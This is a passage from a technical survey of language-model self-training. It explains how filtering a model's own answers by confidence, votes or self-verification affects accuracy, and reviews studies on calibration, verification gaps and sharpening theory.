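On a single question, write $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the model's responses. The average quality after reweighting is $\mathbb{E}[wu]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, so the gain is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[wu]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[wu] - \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[u]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

Since $\mathbb{E}[w]$ is positive, the sign of the covariance alone determines whether filtering helps or hurts. Biologists use the same formula for natural selection, with $w$ as the number of offspring and $u$ as an inherited trait.

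Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a question and 60 are right. The filter keeps 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| Kept answers | 48 | 12 | 60 | 80% |

The formula gives the same result. Here $\mathbb{E}[w] = 0.6$ and $\mathbb{E}[wu] = 0.48$, so the covariance is $0.48 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ and the gain is $0.12/0.6 = 0.20$. The relative gap is 0.5, because filtering removes half of the 40-point shortfall.

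For any accuracy $p$, a filter that keeps a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones produces a gain of

$$\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

If $a$ equals $b$, the gain is zero however few answers the filter keeps, so strictness alone doesn't help. If $b$ is larger than $a$, filtering does harm. The gain is also zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, because filtering then can't change the proportion that are right.

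Filtering can improve accuracy even when most of the kept answers are wrong. If only 20 of the 100 answers were right, the same filter would keep 16 right answers and 24 wrong ones. The training labels would then be 40% accurate, twice the original figure.

A majority vote is a more extreme filter. In the restaurant example, it raised accuracy on the question from 62.5% to 100% when five of the eight responses were right, and lowered it from 25% to zero when only two were. The overall gap is the average of such gains and losses, so it can be well above zero even when training lowers accuracy on many questions.

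### Five premises

The inequality covers one round, and a developer cannot compute either of its terms without gold labels. The general case for self-training rests on five premises:

1. Confident answers are more often right. In the notation above, $\text{Cov}(w,u)/\mathbb{E}[w]$ is positive on average over questions.
2. Good answers are within the model's reach. If the model almost never samples the right answer, there is nothing useful to reweight. Theorists express this through coverage, a quantity that appears in the guarantees of Huang, Block and colleagues.
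3. The errors that survive the filter do not add up to a common mistake.
4. The student fits the labels and generalises from them, so that the gain carries over to questions outside the training set.
5. All of this holds again in the next round, for a model that the earlier rounds have changed.

Song and colleagues state conditions close to the first, second and fourth. The model's responses must vary in quality, its judgements must be informative, and the update must reproduce the filtered distribution. They add that the fitting error is often small for a sufficiently expressive model.

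The premise about surviving errors needs separate treatment because the student uses the same weights for every question. Suppose the wrong labels have a common cause, such as leaving out the first item on every bill. The student could learn this as a rule and apply it even to bills that the teacher had added up correctly, which would increase $\varepsilon$ in the inequality. Wilson and colleagues argue that whether the errors share a pattern like this matters more than how often the labels are wrong. They found that majority-vote errors were largely unrelated across questions, although a model trained on gold labels still performed better.

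### What Song and colleagues measured

The gap can be measured without training. Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per question, had a model judge each response once, and used gold labels to compare the accuracy of the responses it kept with the accuracy of all the responses. Measuring the gap this way avoids mistaking better formatting after training for better reasoning.

They tested base models, which have had no instruction training, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. The models judged responses in three ways. In the multiple-choice form, the score is the probability the model assigns to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the written form, the model writes a short justification followed by a verdict or a grade from 1 to 10. In the tournament form, the model compares responses in pairs and the winners advance.

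The table shows some of the results on GSM8K. The multiple-choice filter keeps the top fifth of responses to each question, and the written filter keeps responses with a grade of at least 8.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap, multiple choice (points) | Gap, written grade (points) | Relative gap, written grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5% |
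| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 5.3 | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.4 | 2.1 | 14.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 4.9 | 3.4 | 12.2% |

Song and colleagues' results suggest that written judgements from very small models are almost useless as a filter. They conclude more broadly that small models cannot improve themselves, and report that Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B have no positive gap with nearly all methods. Their figures support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The other two models mostly have small positive gaps, and Qwen-2 0.5B has a larger multiple-choice gap than the 72B model in the same family.

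The result for Qwen-1.5 14B is more worrying. The model solves nearly two thirds of the problems, but the answers it rates highest by multiple choice are less accurate than its average answer. A developer without gold labels would have no direct way to notice this. Song and colleagues point out that a small labelled set would be enough to detect the negative correlation and reverse the weights. Written judgements were more reliable, with a positive gap for every medium-sized or large model. Combining methods often helped. For Qwen-2 1.5B, keeping only the responses that passed both filters in the table gave a gap of 7.7 points.

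Their best-known finding is that the relative gap grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. With written grades, the relative gap rises with model size in every family, except for a dip between the 4B and 7B versions of Qwen-1.5. The absolute gap shows no such trend. From Qwen-2 1.5B to 72B, it fell from 2.8 to 2.1 points, while the relative gap rose from 10.0% to 14.3%. Larger models make fewer errors, so the same gain in points is a larger share of them. The trend in the relative gap therefore does not mean that larger models gain more accuracy from filtering. That trend also disappeared in the two instruction-trained Qwen families that the researchers tried, though not in Llama-2-Chat.

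### Judging another model's answers

When a model judges its own answers, changing the model changes both the answers and the judge. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by pairing models of different sizes. The gap grew as the verifier became more capable with the generator held fixed, and shrank as the generator became more capable with the verifier held fixed, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also reports that verifiers find the errors of stronger generators harder to detect. A larger model in self-training is therefore a better judge, but its errors are also harder to detect, and its judging is not guaranteed to improve enough to make up for that.

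Newer models may gain little from filtering their own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks using "verifier gain", the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In the example above, that is 80% minus 60%. Verifier gain was lowest when models judged their own answers and highest when they judged answers from other model families. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models, the gain from self-judgement was close to zero. The measure is computed over all questions together, so a model can score well just by accepting more answers to easy questions. A result near zero despite this advantage is fairly strong evidence that these models could barely tell their own right answers from their wrong ones.

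Part of the problem is that more accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. When one model checked another's answers, it also accepted more wrong ones if the two models' solutions were similar. Lu and colleagues suggest a second cause: reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so asking for another check adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's responses and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This explanation would also reconcile the result with the growing relative gap in *Mind the Gap*, which covers older models.

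A model that cannot usefully judge its answers may still gain from voting on them. TTRL, for instance, improved a DeepSeek reasoning model on AIME 2024. The gap depends on both the model and how its answers are scored, so a model with a near-zero gap under one scoring method could have a large gap under another.

### Tasks with and without a gap

The belief that checking is easier than solving is best supported for problems that require a search. To solve such a problem, a model has to find a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, while to check a solution it only has to confirm that each step is valid. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explicitly bases its method on this argument.

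This describes what an ideal checker would do, and an actual model may not be able to do it. Sudoku is a good test because checking a full grid takes little more than looking for repeated digits. Song and colleagues gave their models 288 four-by-four puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own judgement raised accuracy by 17 points, nearly tripling it. For the three smaller Qwen-2 models, the gain was within a tenth of a point of zero. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked sudokus, and that the smaller ones could not work out the procedure themselves.

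*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar threshold in logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. A model with four billion parameters could improve itself on puzzles with two or three people, but without gold labels it could not progress to puzzles with six to eight. A model with one billion parameters often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones when it revised them. Other researchers have reported gains for models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, so the threshold seems to depend on the task and model family as well as size.

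Factual questions are different because there is usually nothing to work out. A model that does not know who won a tournament cannot check a proposed winner by reasoning. On 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions, Song and colleagues found gaps below one point for every model, and some were negative. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of the questions correctly, and its best filter added 0.3 points. Lu and colleagues also found larger gains in mathematics and logic than on benchmarks that mainly test knowledge.

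In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight models from four families on ten paraphrases of each. After every pass through the data, they asked the models to state each fact and to judge right and wrong versions of it. The models consistently learned to recognise facts before they could produce them. Recognition also survived later training on unrelated facts better than recall did.

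Commercial models showed the same pattern when asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced the right answer 45% of the time and judged proposed answers correctly 73% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and 83%. The difference between the two scores can be misleading, because random guessing would score 50% on the judgements and close to zero on the questions. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, produced no right answers and judged 39% of proposals correctly. Its gap is wider than GPT 5.4's, even though its judgements were worse than random guessing.

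Davidson and colleagues attribute the lack of a gap between recognition and recall on Natural Questions to the models having seen the facts often enough to recall them as well as they recognised them. That is hard to reconcile with a model that got most of the questions wrong. A difference in what the models were judging may explain more. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled half the scores, accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. By the formula above, a filter with those rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the researchers had made the false scores by randomly shifting real ones. In self-training, the wrong answers are the model's own, and it presumably finds them more plausible. The results show that models can recognise facts they fail to recall, but Davidson and colleagues did not test whether a model could improve itself by using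 this ability to correct its own answers.

Another of their experiments suggests one way such a filter could fail. When they retrained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. A filter built on these judgements would pass both, so it could not remove outdated answers.

### The gap after training

Even where a gap exists, it tends to shrink with training. Song and colleagues ran several rounds on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B, filtering by a written verdict of correct or incorrect. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. On the harder MATH problems, this took four rounds. When they filtered by multiple-choice scores instead, using the 7B model, the gap nearly disappeared after one round. Later work offers competing explanations for this decline.

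The first round also showed why the researchers preferred the gap to a plain comparison of scores before and after training. The 7B and 14B models improved by more than their gaps, which the inequality allows because it sets only a minimum. The researchers traced the extra improvement to the answer format. Before training, some correct answers had failed the automatic check because the model had phrased them wrongly, and this stopped after one round.

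Meanwhile the range of answers narrowed. Song and colleagues measured this in the 7B model with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is right. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the model was more often right on a given try but had lost some right answers that it used to find occasionally. This loss did not occur with gold labels as the filter, but it remained with the 72B model, because this stronger judge also accepted some wrong answers and training concentrated the 7B model on them. Over several rounds, an imperfect filter can therefore undermine the premise that the model can still produce good answers.

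A model that gets better at answering does not necessarily get better at judging its answers either. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to verify its own solutions also made it better at solving problems, but that training it to solve problems did not improve its verification. Labels can also get worse, even with a method designed to keep them accurate. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, the accuracy of labels composed from smaller pieces fell from 90.6% to 80.6% over three rounds on tasks in Bash, a command-line language.

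## Measuring confidence and deciding which answers to keep

Self-training relies on confident answers being right more often than other answers. A developer can measure confidence by using token probabilities, counting how often sampled answers agree, or asking the model whether an answer is correct, and these methods can rank the same answers differently. The developer must also choose a rule for turning the scores into training data, and some rules require much more reliable scores than others.

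### Six confidence scores

Let a response $y$ consist of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The sequence log-probability is the logarithm of the probability of the whole response:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

No term in the sum is positive, so each extra token lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. The score therefore favours short responses, whether or not they are correct. The length-normalised form divides the sum by $T$, which removes the direct penalty for length, but predictable filler words can now raise a response's average.

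Token entropy uses the model's whole distribution at each step and not just the probability of the chosen token. The average over the response is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j} \pi(j \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(j \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $j$ runs over the vocabulary and a low value means high confidence. In a long chain of reasoning, the few tokens that state the answer hardly affect this average. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect for Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question selection from GPQA. Over chains of about 602 tokens, the average entropy differed by 0.0005 from the average without the answer token, but by 0.1695 from the entropy at the answer token itself. The score mostly measured how fluent the text was.

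Self-certainty, the reward in Intuitor, measures how far each distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$ over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) = -\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V\,\pi(j \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) proposed the score for choosing among several responses to a question. The score's weakness is that it gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it depends mainly on how small the probabilities of thousands of very unlikely tokens are. It can rise when those probabilities shrink, even if the plausible answers stay equally likely.

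The share of the majority vote needs $n$ samples. If $a_i$ is the final answer of sample $i$, the share for answer $a$ is

$$\hat{p}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

Self-consistency estimates the total probability of an answer across all chains of reasoning, but a mistake the model makes repeatedly also gets a high share of the sampled answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that reasoning makes such repeated mistakes more common. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the probability that two wrong answers to a problem matched was 37.9% without reasoning and 50.9% with it. It rose in all ten combinations of benchmark and model size.

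Finally, the model can give a verdict on its own answer. A program shows the model the answer, asks whether it is correct, and computes

$$\frac{\pi(\text{Yes})}{\pi(\text{Yes}) + \pi(\text{No})}.$$

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, used this score for mathematics and reading comprehension, where there are too many possible answers to list. They found that confidence tended to bunch near zero or one, so fairly reliable answers scored almost the same as very reliable ones. Some studies instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

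### The scores on one small example

In the earlier restaurant bill example, the correct total is $108. A hypothetical model has only five possible responses. With probability 0.4 it writes "96" and stops. Otherwise it writes "The", then "total" or "bill" with equal probability, then always "is", and finally "108" with probability 0.9 or "96" with probability 0.1. Each word or number is one token.

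The probability of "The total is 108" is $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 0.27$. Its log-probability is $-1.31$, or $-0.33$ per token. The table gives the scores for three of the responses. The versions with "bill" score the same as those with "total".

| Response | Probability | Log-probability | Log-probability per token | Mean token entropy | Vote share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
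| 96 | 0.40 | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.67 | 46% |
| The total is 108 | 0.27 | −1.31 | −0.33 | 0.42 | 54% |
| The total is 96 | 0.03 | −3.51 | −0.88 | 0.42 | 46% |

Sequence log-probability selects the wrong answer because the probability of the right one, $108, is split between two wordings. Voting counts both wordings together and narrowly selects $108. The length-normalised score also selects $108, but it ranks "The total is 96" above "96", even though both give the same answer and "96" is 13 times as probable.

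Token entropy is the same for "The total is 108" and "The total is 96". It depends on the distribution at each step and not on which token the model then draws, so two responses that differ only in the last token always tie. The same is true of self-certainty. (In this toy model self-certainty would be infinite, since most tokens have a probability of zero, which never happens in a real language model.)

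### From scores to training data

A fixed threshold keeps every answer that scores at least $\tau$. The amount of training data then depends on the model and the questions, and more answers pass when the model is more confident. A top-fraction filter keeps a set share of the answers, such as the highest-scoring fifth, however good or bad they are. A best-of-$N$ filter keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses to each question, so every question contributes one training example even if all $N$ responses are wrong.

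Soft weighting keeps all the answers but gives some more influence. With the weight $e^{s/\beta}$ from the previous section, a very small $\beta$ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring response, as in best-of-$N$, and a very large $\beta$ weights all responses almost equally. EMPO, one of the methods He and colleagues list, softens the majority vote by giving each response a reward equal to the share of responses with the same meaning.

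In the earlier example with eight responses, the five that reach $108 would each get a reward of 0.625, the two that reach $96 would get 0.25, and the one that reaches $106 would get 0.125. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of $+0.76$, $-1.07$ and $-1.68$. With a hard vote, the advantages were $+0.77$ for the majority and $-1.29$ for the others. Soft voting changes how strongly training discourages each minority answer, but it encourages the majority answer almost as much as hard voting does.

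Weighting votes by confidence appears to add little. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

A score that helps a filter compare answers to different questions may not help it compare responses to the same question. A threshold on the majority's vote share makes the first kind of comparison, and best-of-$N$ makes the second. Bahuguna found that the answer-token margin, which is the log-probability of the chosen option letter minus that of the next best letter, helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones only across questions. Across the whole benchmark, the share of samples with a margin above 10 was 5.9 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.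 Within a question, the difference was −1.4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even samples that disagreed with the majority had a median margin of at least 20.4 (a probability ratio of about 700 million), because the model's reasoning had already settled the answer before it wrote the letter.

### Purity, quantity and difficulty

A stricter filter usually gives purer labels, but fewer of them and mostly for easier questions. Suppose a model faces 100 easy and 100 hard questions, each with two possible answers. A sampled response is right 90% of the time on an easy question and 50% of the time on a hard one. With eight samples per question, the binomial distribution gives these expected results:

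| Minimum agreement | Questions kept | Correct labels | Purity | Hard questions among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 172 | 136 | 79% | 42% |
| 6 of 8 | 125 | 111 | 88% | 23% |
| 7 of 8 | 88 | 85 | 96% | 8% |
| 8 of 8 | 44 | 43 | 99% | 2% |

Requiring unanimity removes almost all the wrong labels, but also two thirds of the correct ones and nearly every hard question.

*MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) reports similar figures for real benchmarks. Its system leaves the model's weights unchanged and builds a memory of useful reasoning steps, but it takes its pseudo-labels from majority votes and keeps them only where the responses agree. Tong and Gong audited these labels for GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

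| Benchmark | Questions kept | Accuracy of kept labels | Accuracy of the vote on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 442 of 500 | 96.8% | 89.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 18 of 30 | 94.4% | 59.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 17 of 30 | 76.5% | 53.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 159 of 198 | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| MMLU-Pro Physics | 181 of 200 | 88.4% | 83.0% |
| MMLU-Pro Engineering | 165 of 200 | 83.0% | 72.3% |

Filtering made the labels more accurate on every benchmark, by between 5 and 35 points. It also removed most of the questions the model found hard. Subtracting the results for the kept questions from those for all questions suggests that the vote was right on only about 31% of the discarded MATH-500 questions and about one of the twelve discarded from AIME 2024. These estimates are rough because the accuracy on all questions is an average over several runs. Many of the kept labels were still wrong on some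 benchmarks, including 4 of the 17 on AIME 2025. These errors seemed to do little harm in this system. When Tong and Gong excluded the wrongly labelled questions from the training of its selection component, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 60.0%, compared with 60.3% with them included.

The purest labels also tend to have the least to teach about their own questions, since a unanimous vote leaves every GRPO advantage at zero. In one experiment, a moderate threshold worked best. Kulkarni (2025), in *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, used a three-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text to identify attributes of products, such as the pattern on a suitcase. After a small amount of supervised training, the model was 75.1% accurate. It then gave seven responses for each attribute in 5,000 unlabelled product listings, and Kulkarni trained it with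 DPO to prefer majority answers over minority ones. Accuracy depended on the minimum vote share:

| Minimum vote share | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after DPO | 83.0% | 85.7% | 83.1% | 82.5% |

At the same threshold of 0.5, ordinary fine-tuning on the majority responses reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 66.5%. The drop seems to have been due to the amount of data. Fine-tuning on 1,000 listings raised accuracy to 78.5%, but using 3,000 lowered it to 73%, and using 5,000 lowered it to about 66%. Kulkarni suggests that the small model produced very similar chains of reasoning, so training on them reinforced its early mistakes.

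The threshold cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO improved steadily as the number of listings grew, even with the same starting model and threshold. DPO also lowers the probability of minority answers relative to majority ones, which may have helped. A stricter threshold might have made ordinary fine-tuning work, but Kulkarni varied the threshold only for DPO.

### Calibration and discrimination

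A confidence score is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the differences:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|.$$

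Zero is perfect, although the result depends partly on how the researcher draws the bins.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}}).$$

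A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. It stated a probability for each one before the main attempt. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained:

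| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The average forecast was 61.7%, but the model solved only 10.3% of the problems, giving a very high ECE of 0.513. The forecasts were still informative for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. That estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of which relied on related arguments. Forecasting 10.3% for every problem would have given a perfect ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

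A top-fraction filter needs only a good ranking. Halving every score, or applying any other increasing function, keeps the order the same and so doesn't change which answers are kept. Among the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, about a fifth of the total, the model solved 23.5%, compared with 7.1% of the rest, so those 17 would have been a good choice for a team with time for only that many. But AUROC covers the whole ranking, while a top-fraction filter depends on the top of it, where a few confident mistakes can greatly reduce the accuracy of the kept answers, and the model's most confident forecast was wrong.

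A fixed threshold meant to limit the error rate also needs calibration. Let $u$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the score is calibrated, $\mathbb{E}[u \mid s] = s$, and the accuracy of the kept answers is

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid s \ge \tau] = \mathbb{E}[s \mid s \ge \tau] \ge \tau.$$

If a model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it equals the probability that the answer is correct, a threshold of 0.75 guarantees an expected error rate of at most 25% among the answers kept. Without calibration, the threshold doesn't limit the error rate. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model failed on 76.5% of the problems above that threshold. A later section covers filters that use labelled data to guarantee an error rate.

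Calibration also implies that confident answers are more often right. When $\mathbb{E}[u \mid s] = s$, the covariance between the score $s$ and correctness $u$ equals the variance of $s$, which is positive unless all the scores are the same. The converse does not hold, since a badly miscalibrated score can still have a positive covariance with correctness.

Even a threshold that seems reasonable removes few answers if most scores are close to 1. In *AutoMalDesc*, Apostu, Preda and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to recognise and describe malicious scripts. The model labelled 157,126 scripts, and a series of checks reduced these to 101,277 training examples. One check required a probability of at least 90% for the label "malicious" or "benign", but most probabilities were already near 1. On a separate test set, the same model averaged 89.3% accuracy across five scripting languages,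 so many wrong labels probably passed the threshold.

Apostu and colleagues also discarded scripts whose label changed when they varied the randomness of sampling, which removed about 14% of the data. Accuracy rose to 91.5% after retraining, so the saturated scores did not prevent an improvement, but the 90% figure is a poor measure of how pure the labels were.

### Are confident answers more often right?

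He et al. point out that rewards based on certainty rely on a link between confidence and correctness, and that rewards based on votes rely on a link between agreement and correctness. Researchers can test both assumptions before self-training starts.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. The team also had models estimate the probability that their own proposed answers were true, with promising results on a range of tasks.

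Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the result to free-form answers by grouping responses with the same meaning. They took 50 samples per question and used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions, base models that answered without step-by-step reasoning were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters.

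They explain calibration as a result of pretraining. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its prediction error by moving some probability away from its preferred answers whenever its confidence is 70%. If this adjustment is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. But the adjustment requires the model to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation. Because the explanation also relies on the pretraining objective, it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO.

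The experiments broadly agreed with this account. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident in mathematics. On GSM8K, their most frequent answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the votes. Underconfidence is less harmful to self-training than overconfidence, because a fixed threshold would discard good labels but admit few bad ones.

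Overconfidence can be severe on difficult questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a university course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the corresponding error rate was 28%. Agreement still correlated positively with correctness for every combination of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

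These figures depend on the set-up as well as the model. With GPT-4.1-mini on the same benchmark, Tong and Gong's kept labels were about 80% accurate, whereas Ding's high-agreement answers were 57% to 72% accurate, depending on the prompt and the group of participants. The two studies also defined agreement differently.

With weaker models, the link between agreement and accuracy can disappear. Bahuguna took 64 samples per question on GPQA Diamond. When Qwen2.5-7B's samples agreed most strongly, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 36.9% over all questions. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 28.6% and 31.3%, so accuracy was, if anything, lower when agreement was strong. The high-agreement group was small, and Bahuguna found no explanation for the result.

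Part of the problem on multiple-choice tests is luck. If a model guesses the right option, no score computed from its output can distinguish that answer from an unlucky guess. Althoubi calculates the resulting ceiling on AUROC. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $c$ the accuracy of random guessing, and assume that the model either knows the answer or guesses uniformly. It then knows the answer to a share $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$ of the questions, and the best possible AUROC is

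$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, was 38.6% accurate on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. By this formula, 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses, and no confidence score could have an AUROC above 0.735. Vote share had an AUROC of 0.605. Self-training on such questions would treat these lucky guesses as answers the model knew.

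On mathematics, where lucky guesses are rare, agreement does much better. For the Qwen3 models in Althoubi's study, the AUROC of the vote share was between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500, and between 0.81 and 0.89 on the other four benchmarks combined. The probability-based scores were less dependable, and within a single model the AUROC of entropy at the answer tokens ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks. When Althoubi combined several scores into one predictor for Qwen3-8B, a higher log-probability for the answer tokens raised the predicted chance that the answer was correct with reasoning off, but lowered it with reasoning on.

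The model's own verdict falls in between. For the five open models that Xie and colleagues tested, its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.80 on GSM8K and between 0.75 and 0.86 on TriviaQA. Calibration on TriviaQA was poor, with an ECE between 0.18 and 0.41. These rankings look better than the near-zero gains that Lu and colleagues found when reasoning models judged their own answers, but the two studies used different models and different scores. Xie and colleagues used the probability of "Yes", which can rank two answers even when the model would answer "Yes" to both.

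Stated percentages vary even more between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both at 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences don't reflect calibration alone.

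*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. A single confidence threshold would therefore admit too many errors on hard questions and discard too many correct answers on the easiest ones.

A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Althoubi fitted a combined confidence score on one model family and applied it to others. In five of the six cases, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.86, close to that of a score fitted on the target family. Calibration transferred less well. A score fitted on Gemma-3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted on Olmo-3 itself. Self-training also changes the model every round, so a threshold checked on the original model may stop limiting errors later in the run.

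## Training toward the model's own most likely answers

Each round of self-training moves a model toward the answers it was already most likely to give, and the theory of sharpening describes where this process ends. Huang, Block and colleagues defined the end point, proved that self-training can reach it, and calculated how many samples this takes. Later work extended the analysis to majority votes. These theorems all concern the model's most likely answers. They do not prove that those answers are correct, which is a separate assumption.

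### Log-probability as the reward

The theory uses a very simple self-reward, the log-probability that the starting model $\pi$ gives to a complete response:

$$s(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The response with the highest self-reward is the model's likeliest response, written $y^*(x)$. A trained model $\hat\pi$ counts as $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if it gives $y^*(x)$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a share $\epsilon$ of the questions:

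$$P_x\big[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1-\delta\big] \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

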